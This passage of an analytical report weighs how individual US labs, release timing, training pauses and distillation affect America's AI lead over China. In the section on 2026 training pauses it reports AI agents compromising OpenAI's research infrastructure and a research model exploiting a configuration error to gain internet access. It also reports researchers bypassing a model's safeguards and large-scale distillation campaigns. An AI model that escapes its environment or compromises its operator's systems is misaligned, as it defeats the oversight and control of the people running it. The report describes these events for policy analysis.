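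Zero arguably understates what Anthropic had achieved by that date. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it, addresses this problem. If the American labs joined the contest one at a time, each would add some amount to the lead when it joined. A lab's Shapley value is the average amount it adds across every possible joining order, of which there are 120 for five labs.

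If Anthropic joins first, it creates a lead of 7.8 points by itself. If it joins after OpenAI, it adds nothing. Averaging all 120 orders by hand would be tedious, but there is a shortcut. Cut the 8.1-point lead into slices, and share each slice equally among the labs whose models reach it:

1. All five labs are at least 1.06 points ahead of Qwen3.7-Max, so each gets a fifth of that slice, or 0.21.
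2. Every lab except xAI reaches the next 0.32 points, so those four get 0.08 each.
3. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reach the next 0.50 points and get 0.17 each.
4. OpenAI and Anthropic alone reach the next 5.93 points, the biggest slice by far, and get 2.97 each.
5. OpenAI alone reaches the last 0.29 points.

The shortcut works because, among the labs that can reach a slice, the first to join gets the credit for it, and each is equally likely to be first.

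| Lab | Share of the credit (Shapley value) | Difference made (leave-one-out) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.7 | 0.3 |
| Anthropic | 3.4 | 0 |
| Google | 0.5 | 0 |
| Meta | 0.3 | 0 |
| xAI | 0.2 | 0 |
| Total | 8.1 | 0.3 |

The calculation assumes that the lead is zero before any American lab has joined. In reality, the US would be far behind China without these five companies. But a different starting point would change all five shares by the same amount, so their order would stay the same.

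Both columns are correct, but they measure different things. Credit is relevant to a government that wants to reward the companies behind the American lead, while difference made shows what would happen without a particular lab. A company that says it is responsible for a large part of America's lead may be right about the credit, but the lead wouldn't necessarily shrink by that much without the company.

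Critics who dismiss every lab's effect as negligible cannot show, by considering one lab at a time, that OpenAI and Anthropic could both stop without consequence. If both stopped at the same time, the effect could be much larger than the two separate estimates suggest.

### How often the lead changes hands

Epoch AI also measured how long each model stayed at the top. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 new leaders up to June 2026, and they led for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

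The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* takes this as a sign of much fiercer competition. That is partly right, but a company can stay in the lead even if each of its models leads only briefly. By our count, only eight of the changes moved the lead from one company to another. In most of the others, OpenAI replaced its own model with a better one. Since September 2024, OpenAI has had three unbroken runs in the lead, each longer than six months. From January 2025 to June 2026, it led on 501 of 546 days, and Google led on the other 45.

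That count excludes 5 February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which beat the previous leader, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which beat both. Epoch AI also treats any increase in the score, however small, as a change of leader, and ranks past models by their current scores. It notes that some changes fall within the margin of error, and that counting only statistically significant ones would make several leads last longer.

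How long the leading lab stays ahead matters as much as how far ahead it is. OpenAI can still open a large lead over other American labs, but they now close it much faster. At the end of 2023, removing OpenAI would have cut the 9.0-point US lead over China by 4.9 points, almost exactly as much as in mid-May 2026. OpenAI kept that margin over other American labs for almost seven months in 2023 and 2024, but kept the equivalent margin for only five weeks in 2026. The early scores are noisy, but the difference in duration is clear.

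### China's lead rotates more

The best Chinese model and the best American model each changed ten times between January 2025 and June 2026, but a different company took the top position in its country in eight of the Chinese changes and only four of the American ones. Among Chinese companies, DeepSeek led for 262 days, Alibaba for 154, Moonshot for 117 and Z.ai for 13.

Deleting a Chinese lab would have widened the gap, on average by 1.6 points for DeepSeek, 0.5 for Alibaba, 0.2 for Moonshot and almost nothing for Z.ai. Nearly all of DeepSeek's effect comes from before August 2025, and from then on it averages only about 0.1 points. At the end of January 2025, China depended on DeepSeek about as much as the United States depended on OpenAI. Without DeepSeek's R1, the best Chinese model would have been Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max, and the American lead would have been 9.3 points instead of 3.0.

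In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) argues that China has "no single point of failure" because dozens of its companies build competitive models, while the American frontier is largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Some of the Chinese developers came from other industries. DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund, and the phone maker Xiaomi released its first MiMo models only in 2025. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026 after training it entirely on Chinese chips.

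The scores support part of this argument. If the two best Chinese labs had vanished on 30 June 2026, the best Chinese score would have dropped by 1.8 points, or about six weeks of progress. Without the two best American labs, the best American score would have dropped by 6.2 points, or five months of progress. China's top four labs were within 3.5 points of one another, while the United States had two labs at the top and three more grouped well behind them.

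However, much of Gul's evidence concerns popularity. LongCat rose to the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, within weeks, and MiMo came to account for nearly a fifth of the site's traffic, but customers there may choose a model because it is cheap. Epoch AI's table has no score for either model family, so by that measure China has four strong labs, not dozens. Having many strong labs also wouldn't protect China from a problem that affects all of them, such as a chip shortage. And even with both OpenAI and Anthropic removed, the United States would still have been slightly ahead.

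### Where a missing lab's staff, chips and ideas would go

The estimate of 2.4 points is probably too high because it comes from deleting a lab's models from a table, without accounting for what its researchers, chips and customers' money would have added to other labs. Most of the researchers would have worked for rivals or founded new companies, as the OpenAI researchers who started Anthropic did. Nvidia would have sold the chips to someone else, and some of the customers' money would have paid for other labs' training. Google or Anthropic would probably have been stronger without OpenAI.

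The transfer would not have been complete. Investors might have put less money into American AI if ChatGPT had never shown how popular AI could be, and a team that works well in one company may work less well when its members are scattered. Epoch AI's scores don't measure either effect, so the size of the correction is a matter of judgment.

The calculation also leaves Chinese models unchanged, although some of their progress depended on OpenAI. R1 might have come later or been weaker without o1 to follow. The early 2025 snapshot, in which China would have led, is therefore the least reliable of the three, because it removes o1 but keeps R1. This is a second reason to think the estimate exaggerates OpenAI's contribution.

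The one substantial reason to think 2.4 points is too low is that American labs also learned from OpenAI and had to keep up with it to retain their customers. Google and Anthropic might have released their own reasoning models later without o1. The estimate would be too low if OpenAI's absence had slowed its American rivals more than it slowed Chinese labs. If it had slowed both by the same amount, this influence would cancel out. We think 2.4 points is more likely to be too high, because the movement of staff, chips and customers would have helped American rivals far more than Chinese ones, but we cannot prove this from the scores alone.

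All of these figures are for removing a whole lab. Delaying or canceling one model affects only part of a lab's output, so it should normally lower the American frontier by less. But a lab's decision can also raise Chinese capability, and that effect isn't limited by how much the lab adds to the American frontier. If a lab published the weights of its best model, Chinese developers could use them immediately, and the gap could shrink by several points even if the lab had contributed nothing to the American frontier.

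## What happens to the lead when one lab releases sooner, later or not at all?

A model can exist for months before its release date, the day when outsiders can first use it. For most of the time between OpenAI's announcement of o3 and its release, the best model the public could use was o1, which scores 4.4 points lower than o3 on the ECI. Some models never reach the index. Epoch AI lists Google's AI co-mathematician, from May 2026, as unreleased and gives it no score.

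Delaying a release doesn't necessarily slow development, because a lab can use the model in its own research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that AI agents at OpenAI have taken over some of the troubleshooting that support staff used to do. The agents still needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Withholding a model may also free the chips that would have run it for customers, though the lab then loses revenue that pays for more chips.

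When a lab pauses training, by contrast, development slows at once, but the lab can still release models it has already finished, so the public frontier may not show the effect for months. For the China argument, release dates matter most if the lead is valuable because American businesses use better models. If it is valuable because AI helps to build better AI, the pace of development inside the labs matters more, and no public index measures that.

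### What a four-week delay would have cost

The effect of a late release is easier to estimate than the effect of a training pause. We used the same Epoch AI table as when we deleted whole labs, but shifted one lab's release dates and left the other labs' dates unchanged.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.3 points, on 23 April 2026. If it had waited four weeks, the best public American model until 21 May would have been OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 3.4 points lower at 157.9. After that date, the public frontier would have been the same as it actually was. Delaying GPT-5.3 Codex by four weeks would have lowered the frontier by only 0.3 points, because Anthropic released the almost equally good Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day.

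We repeated this for every OpenAI release from January 2025 to June 2026, multiplied each loss by the number of days it lasted, and divided the total by the 546 days in the period:

352.5 point-days ÷ 546 days = 0.65 points

At 1.25 points a month, that is about half a month of lead. The same calculation for the other labs gives smaller numbers.

| Who releases four weeks later | Average loss in the US lead | In days of progress |
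|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.65 points | 16 |
| Google | 0.21 points | 5 |
| Anthropic, Meta or xAI, each alone | 0 | 0 |
| All five labs together | 0.95 points | 23 |

A delay by a lab that sets no records does not reduce the lead, however good its models are. OpenAI set most of the records in this period, so its delay alone would have reduced the lead by about two-thirds as much as a delay by the whole industry. The loss of 0.65 points is still small, at about a quarter of the 2.4-point revision to Epoch AI's own estimates of the gap and about a twelfth of what the ChinaTalk analysis attributed to distillation.

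Releasing earlier has a slightly larger effect than releasing later by the same amount. If OpenAI had brought the same releases forward by four weeks, the average lead would have grown by 0.74 points, or 18 days of progress, because some of its models would have come out before Google models that actually preceded them. An eight-week delay would have reduced the lead by 1.2 points, a little less than twice the effect of a four-week delay, because rivals would have filled more of the gap.

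Cancelling a model reduces the US lead most at first. Suppose OpenAI had never released GPT-5.5 or its Pro version. The public frontier would have been 3.4 points lower until 28 May, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, then 3.0 points lower until 9 June, when Claude Fable 5 came out, and 0.3 points lower after that. In this example, the lead would have been noticeably smaller for only about seven weeks, provided that Claude Fable 5 stayed available.

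These estimates apply only to release dates. They assume that each delayed model was ready on its actual release date, that the delay did not slow work on the next model, and that neither American nor Chinese rivals changed their plans.

### OpenAI's releases after DeepSeek-R1

The best-known attempt to speed up came in January 2025, when Sam Altman wrote on X, after DeepSeek released R1, that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. That February, R1 was within 0.4% of the best American model on the Arena leaderboard, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* (2026).

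OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January and GPT-4.5 on 27 February, but both score below its earlier model o1 in Epoch AI's table. OpenAI did not set a new record until it released o3 on 16 April, 12 weeks after R1. By then Google had raised the American frontier with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The American lead over R1 on the ECI grew from 3.0 points to 7.4, and Google and OpenAI each contributed half of the increase.

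It is hard to attribute any of this to the promise. It may have led OpenAI to release o3-mini or GPT-4.5 sooner, but neither model widened the lead. It may also have brought o3 forward, but OpenAI had announced o3 a month before R1, and the table does not show when OpenAI would otherwise have released it. Google's contribution could have come at the same time regardless of what OpenAI did.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

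In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5, a leading model, three days after releasing it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that on 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

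The public frontier did not move, because the slightly higher-scoring GPT-5.5 Pro was still available. The best Chinese score did not change either. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, but it scored below Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, so the gap stayed at 8.1 points.

The suspension did make the US lead more dependent on OpenAI. With Fable 5 unavailable, the best model from any other company was Claude Opus 4.8, 3.0 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro. The previous section put OpenAI's contribution to the lead on 30 June at 0.3 points because it counted Fable 5. If we count only models that people could use that day, the contribution was 3.0 points. One lab's importance can therefore depend heavily on whether its closest rival's model is available, although the correction raises the 18-month average by only about 0.1 points.

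DW reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. If GPT-5.6 was better than GPT-5.5 Pro, this restriction may have held back the public frontier more than the suspension of Fable 5 did.

The ban was a government order, so it is weak evidence about what happens when a lab chooses to delay. DW notes that it also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, whereas a lab that only postpones a release keeps its whole staff working with the model. The government let selected government organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June, before the public could use either model, so the publicly available models are a poor guide to what the state could use.

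Fable 5 came back with tighter limits. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around its safeguards, and Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back* describes a new filter that blocks their technique more than 99% of the time. When the filter blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Some users with legitimate programming questions would therefore get the older model, which scores 2.7 points lower. Even a restored release can thus be partial. Anthropic said that less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. If so, keeping Fable 5 off the market did little to restrict that ability, although Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger.

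### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI's pauses that summer and autumn affected development directly. On 20 July it discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it shut down a service used for training. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (RL) on its latest models intended for release. RL is a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company's largest planned RL run was still on hold while smaller runs went ahead. In a separate statement, OpenAI stressed that the pause "did not halt all research".

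The second pause followed an incident in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments so it could find and fix the weaknesses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it had also restarted "internal inference", its own use of the models. This pause therefore went further than a late release, because it took away a tool that OpenAI's researchers might have used to build the next model.

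Other American labs kept going when OpenAI paused training in August. The title of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts the pause with Meta's faster pace. OpenAI's new models were still among those that overtook Kimi K3 by mid-September, as we would expect if a training pause takes time to affect releases.

The two announced pauses lasted about 25 days in total. Even if the American frontier had not advanced at all in that time, the lead would have shrunk by only about one point, too little for the ECI to detect. The lead could have shrunk more if the delay to OpenAI's largest run held back a major model, but the company has not published the schedule needed to work that out.

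Anthropic's six-week training delay is a harder test because Anthropic was in the lead when it disclosed the delay in November. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* names Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as the best public model at the time. The zero we calculated for Anthropic up to June 2026 therefore does not apply to this delay. How much the delay reduces the US lead depends on how close the next American lab was, and it will take several more releases to find out.

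### Why the gap after a pause proves little

In November, Chinese models were about as far behind as usual or slightly further, despite OpenAI's pauses. The pauses may still have made the gap smaller than it would otherwise have been, because Chinese labs had problems of their own that autumn. Tom's Hardware reports that the US government tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia, and that Zhipu had allegedly postponed releases for lack of chips. Anthropic and others had also made their models harder to distill. If these measures slowed China by a month while the pauses slowed the United States by two weeks, the gap would have grown by two weeks instead of a month.

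Timing also makes a pause's effect hard to measure. A model released in September had mostly finished training before the September pause began, so its score could not reflect that pause. By the time the affected models come out, labs will have bought more chips and changed their methods, and their rivals will have released new models.

A lab's reasons for pausing or accelerating can also distort estimates of the effect. OpenAI paused because its models had become good enough at hacking to escape its controls, so its pauses came at a time of rapid progress. Comparing the months after a pause with ordinary months would therefore understate how much pausing reduces the lead. Labs tend to promise accelerations when a rival has just caught up and the gap is unusually small. The lead is then likely to recover somewhat once the next American model appears, even without an acceleration, so the same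 comparison could overstate the effect of accelerating.

A better test would compare a lab's internal schedule from before a pause with what it finished afterwards. Outsiders would still have to estimate how rivals changed their plans, and economic models are useful for this.

### How rivals respond in Gan's model

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three identical American labs racing through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making models more capable. A faster lab is more likely to win a commercial prize, but speed also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy every lab's business.

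At full speed, each lab puts half of its computing power into this research and gets through the period in 18 months. If a lab uses *x* percent instead, its arrival time *T*, in months, follows from:

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^1.5 − 1)

Halving the share to 25% makes the right-hand side about 3.59, which gives 22.1 months. Halving the effort lengthens the time to arrival by less than a quarter, for two reasons. Gan assumes that research has diminishing returns, so a lab needs four times the computing power to go twice as fast. He also assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a slower lab does more of its work after computing power has grown.

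This calculation covers one lab by itself. To include rivals, Gan has each lab choose the share that maximises its own expected payoff, given what the others do. A year's head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning against a rival by 2.5. All the labs would be better off under a common rule that limited each to 0.06% and stretched the takeoff period to 69 months, but none wants to keep to that pace alone. The rule would help them because one lab would still win the prize and a catastrophe would be much less likely.

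Gan then makes one lab slow down and lets its two rivals respond. We calculated the arrival times below from his formula, except for the 69-month figure.

| Restrained lab's research share | Its arrival | Rivals' research share | Rivals' arrival | Part of the common rule's risk reduction achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 69 months | 35% | 20.1 months | 27% |
| 5% | 33.1 months | 44% | 18.7 months | 28% |
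| 10% | 28.2 months | 46% | 18.5 months | 30% |

When one lab nearly stops, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%. The probability of a catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if all three labs follow the rule. When the rivals finish matters more for the national lead. The first American lab finishes about two months later than it otherwise would, although the restrained lab finishes more than four years later.

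The country loses those two months only because the rivals respond. The labs start out level, so if the other two had kept to their plans, the country would have lost no time. A calculation like ours, which holds rivals' releases fixed, can therefore understate how much one lab's restraint changes the lead.

The estimate could also overstate the loss to the American lead, because rivals in Gan's model do not always slow down. When one lab falls behind, each of the others has a better chance of winning. That gives each a reason to hurry, because an extra month of speed now improves its chances by more, and a reason for caution, because it has more to lose in a catastrophe. With three labs, rivals respond to a slight slowdown by slowing down too only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps whether or not it wins. Gan sets the ratio at exactly three, where the two effects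 cancel and rivals do not respond. If the prize were smaller, they would speed up, which would offset some or all of the loss.

The numbers depend heavily on such assumptions. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and he sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs spend 50% on research. Each lab chooses one share for the whole period and cannot react to events, and safety spending stays at 5%. Gan calls the result an illustrative scenario, not an estimate. The model also has no Chinese labs, so the two-month delay equals two months of lost lead only if China's progress stays the same. We would rely on the model for the idea that rivals may respond only partly, and much less for the 35% figure.

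In a model with different rules from Gan's, one lab's restraint can have a far larger effect. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can each stop for good at any time. A firm wants to continue as long as the percentage gain in profit from going further exceeds the added risk of disaster. Past a certain point, each firm would rather stop, but only if its rival does too. If each can see immediately when the other stops, one firm's decision to stop at that point makes the other stop as well, so one lab could halt the whole American frontier.

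That result requires fast and reliable information. Fudenberg and Koh find that when a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a long delay, both may keep racing forever, because stopping first gives the other too much time to pull ahead. Real pauses are also temporary, so rivals need to know when they end. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October, so a rival that had stopped in response and relied on public statements would have stayed stopped three weeks longer than OpenAI.

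## Does a faster release by a US lab also speed up Chinese labs?

When a US lab releases a model earlier, Chinese developers can query, study and copy it earlier. Chinese labs can also gain from US labs' work through published methods, proof that an idea works, distillation, open weights, staff moves and theft. Economists call such gains spillovers. Release dates matter a great deal for some of these channels and hardly at all for others.

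### Published methods and proof that an idea works

In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind almost every current language model, and labs in both countries have built on it since. But a published method does not necessarily help followers catch up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on whether labs with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can compete, points out that the transformer saves more computing power in larger training runs, so the richest labs gain most from it. American labs can also read about DeepSeek's techniques. And a lab can release a model without publishing its methods.

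OpenAI did that with o1, and DeepSeek's R1 still followed four months later. Epoch AI compares the effect of such a proof to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed once one had done it. It also cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew only the outline of the system's design built a version that scored 80% on a standard test, compared with 90% for the original. Copying can also take less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computing power behind o1, though its figure for o1 is a guess.

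According to Caixin Global (2026), US agencies allege that DeepSeek had been distilling American models since late 2024 to make training data for R1. If so, the four months reflect both distillation and what DeepSeek learned from seeing that o1's approach worked. American rivals also learned from o1, perhaps faster. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the approach within about two weeks.

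If DeepSeek needed o1 as a signal, releasing o1 one month later would have delayed R1 by about a month, and the US lead in months would have stayed the same. But an announcement can provide the signal without a release, as OpenAI's early announcement of o3 may have done. Epoch AI notes that even a lab that understood a new method immediately would need a new training run to respond, and that run might take three months.

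### The 2026 disclosures on distillation

Distillation depends more directly on public access, because the lab copying a stronger model has to send it many questions and record its answers and, if possible, its reasoning. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it says Chinese labs get around this by using resellers who run networks of fraudulent accounts.

Anthropic's February report, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accused three labs of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 such accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, a Chinese start-up, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gives much larger numbers. The daily averages below are calculated from its totals, counting May to July as 92 days.

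| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

These totals measure access to Claude, which is only loosely related to how much the labs learned. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned its answers as their own, and kept some exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning transcripts it had already collected.

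Other American developers have reported similar activity. Lawfare reports that Google described an attack on Gemini involving 100,000 queries. In September, OpenAI said it had found a campaign involving more than 15,000 users and linked the core of the campaign to Moonshot, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. That month, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

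Chinese labs seem able to start distilling a US model almost as soon as it is released, and keeping a model private seems to prevent this. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use.

Caixin Global reports that the advisory accuses Moonshot of using a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. This allegation is harder to reconcile with the release dates, because the June suspension meant the public had access to Fable 5 for only about 18 days before Moonshot released Kimi K3. Data collected in that time could have affected only the last stages of training. According to Anthropic, most of Moonshot's traffic went to Opus, an older and less capable family of models.

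### What the accused labs and their defenders say

Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK. Alibaba did not immediately respond to questions about Anthropic's September report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the American allegations groundless. But it also described distillation as a common and neutral practice, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026). That description disputes whether distillation is wrong more than whether it happened.

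Some American companies share part of this view. In July, Nvidia's chief executive published a letter, co-signed by Meta and Microsoft, defending distillation as an essential technique and asking policymakers not to confuse it with taking data without authorisation. Charles O'Neill, who runs model training at Baseten, an American company that sells access to Chinese models, told The Indian Express (*Is China really stealing AI from American companies?*) that the story that all Chinese capability comes from Anthropic is less true than people claim.

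The accusers have not published server logs or training data, and they compete with the companies they accuse. The government's advisory is not fully independent support either, because OpenAI and Anthropic pressed hard for the investigation, according to Caixin Global. Still, several American companies have described similar campaigns, and Anthropic gives enough operational detail that complete fabrication seems unlikely. Large-scale distillation probably took place, but its effects are much harder to determine.

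### How far distillation can offset a tenfold shortage of computing power

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI asks whether better methods, copied methods or distillation could make up for this shortage. Copied methods help both sides, and Epoch AI finds little reason to expect the poorer labs to invent better methods faster, since the richer labs can run more experiments and pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

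Distillation is the one approach that clearly favours the follower. It needs surprisingly little data. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with about 4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, if each of 10 million exchanges contained about 10,000. The results of DeepSeek's experiment also show the limits of the technique:

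| Model | Active parameters | AIME (mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Even the largest student model scored below its teacher, and the smallest scored less than half as high as the teacher on both tests. Epoch AI adds that distilled models may do well on particular benchmarks and worse elsewhere, and that a lab still needs to do its own reinforcement learning to build strong reasoning models.

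Its overall judgment, which it calls weak, is that distillation can reduce the computing power a lab needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. For example, a lab with a tenth of the leader's computing power and a fivefold saving would perform as if it had half the leader's computing power. That would explain why Chinese labs stay within months of the frontier but have not passed it.

### Open weights, staff moves and theft

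Publishing a model's weights helps followers more than selling access does. Anyone can run the model, train it further or distill it, and the original lab cannot ban accounts or withdraw the model later. But the benefit depends on how good the model is. Meta's Llama models are the best-known American example. Llama 4 Maverick scored only about 133 on the ECI, almost seven points below DeepSeek's R1, which already had open weights, so Maverick cannot have raised the Chinese frontier much. Earlier Llama models may have helped more, when Chinese labs had fewer strong models of their own. In August 2026 Meta published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, so Chinese labs can still get new American models this way.

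Staff moves have little to do with release dates, because an employee who joins a rival knows about unreleased models as well as released ones. Epoch AI observes that researchers move in both directions, and that the great majority of Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Staff moves may therefore help the United States overall.

Stealing a model's weights would give a Chinese lab the whole model at once, and the theft could happen before the model is released. Delaying the release could even make theft more attractive, because there would be no public version to distill until then. But the US lab can also use the time to improve its defences, as Anthropic did during its six-week training delay.

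Official statements about stolen AI sometimes refer to distillation rather than stolen weights. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) says that a White House memorandum from April describes foreign entities breaking into American networks to extract models. But in the passage that Lawfare quotes, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who wrote the memorandum, accused those entities of campaigns to distill American systems. He added that the copies do not match the full capabilities of the originals.

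### How long a leader that stopped would stay ahead

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, combines these channels in a simple model. A follower progresses by its own research, at a rate *a*, and by diffusion, which means learning from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the capability gap *G* each month. If the leader stops, the gap therefore shrinks at this rate:

dG/dt = −(a + δG)

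Starting from a gap of G₀, the solution is:

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower catches up when G reaches zero. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives e^(δT) = 1 + δG₀/a, so the catch-up time is:

T = ln(1 + δG₀/a) / δ

This is longer than the raw lead, the number of months by which the follower trailed before the leader stopped. A follower that was keeping pace was moving at a speed of a + δG₀, so the raw lead is G₀/(a + δG₀). If *u* stands for δG₀/a, the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops, then:

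T ÷ raw lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

Gan takes a raw lead of six months and a catch-up time of about 12 months from the AI Futures Project. The ratio of catch-up time to lead is then 2, which requires u to be about 3.9. Diffusion would supply 3.9/4.9, or 80%, of the follower's initial progress and would close about 13% of the remaining gap each month. The follower would cover 69% of the gap in the first six months and need another six for the remaining 31%, because it would have less and less left to copy.

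The 80% follows from the two inputs, and Gan says nobody measured it. With the same catch-up time, a raw lead of four months would give 94%, and a raw lead of eight months would give 58%. Both inputs are judgments about a future period when AI does much of the research, so they may not describe Chinese labs today.

Gan then uses a fuller version of the model, in which computing power grows and better models speed up research. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time by 2.9 months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, roughly what chip restrictions might do, lengthens it by only 1.3 months. The comparison mainly shows that limiting what followers can copy works sooner than limiting the growth of their computing power, because slower growth leaves the follower's initial research speed unchanged and takes effect gradually. It does not show that diffusion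 matters more than the follower's own research, since halving *a* and halving δ in the simple formula each add a little over four months.

### What a faster leader gains

Gan's equations also cover a leader that keeps moving. If it advances at a steady speed ν, faster than the follower's own research, the gap settles at:

G* = (ν − a) / δ

At that gap, the follower moves at a + δG*, which equals ν, so in this model a leader that permanently speeds up eventually speeds up the follower by the same amount. Suppose the leader becomes 20% faster, starting from the six-month lead above. The gap in capability eventually grows by 25%, but the lead in time grows by only about a week, from 6.0 to about 6.3 months, because both countries now advance faster. How much a government benefits therefore depends on whether it cares about the gap in capability or the lead in months.

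A single early release has a temporary effect. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026 raised the public frontier by 3.4 points, compared with a release four weeks later. Applying Gan's 13% a month to ECI scores is a rough exercise, but it shows the pattern:

1. The US lead is 3.4 points larger at first.
2. Over the four weeks, Chinese labs learn enough from the better model to gain about 0.4 points, so the extra lead falls to 3.0.
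3. After four weeks, the American frontier is where it would have been anyway. Chinese models are still 0.4 points better than they would have been, so the lead is 0.4 points smaller.
4. That loss fades by about half every five months.

The early release widens the US lead by a large amount for a short time, then narrows it by a smaller amount for longer. Multiplied by its duration, each change comes to 2.9 point-months, so the two cancel exactly. The equation gives this result for any release brought forward in this way, whatever the value of δ, as long as the early release has no lasting effect on American progress. Whether the early release was worthwhile then depends on when the lead matters. It would help in a crisis in May and do slight harm in one in September.

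Real diffusion will be less smooth, since Chinese labs release models only every few months. The effect on the gap could also have either sign once the assumptions change:

- **Positive.** A release widens the lead if it moves the American frontier and followers can learn little from it, for example because the lab hides the model's reasoning and blocks resellers quickly.
- **Close to zero.** If an equally good American model is already public, another release neither raises the frontier nor gives followers much that is new.
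- **Negative.** A lab that is behind its American rivals but ahead of Chinese labs would shrink the gap by publishing its weights. A lab could also shrink it by selling a leading model with weaker protection against distillation than its rivals have.

The last possibility is that a US lab could weaken the US lead without being the leader, because distillers may switch to whichever frontier model is least protected. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up trying to distill Fable 5's hacking ability because of its safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and the leading model of another American lab. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic's newer defences cut the data that distillers collected by 90 to 99%, and that unnamed sources said this pushed Chinese labs towards OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Nobody has publicly verified the claims about Astra. If they are correct, the least protected American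 frontier model determines how fast US capabilities spread to Chinese labs, and one lab's good defences would achieve little unless others followed.

### Revenue and user data

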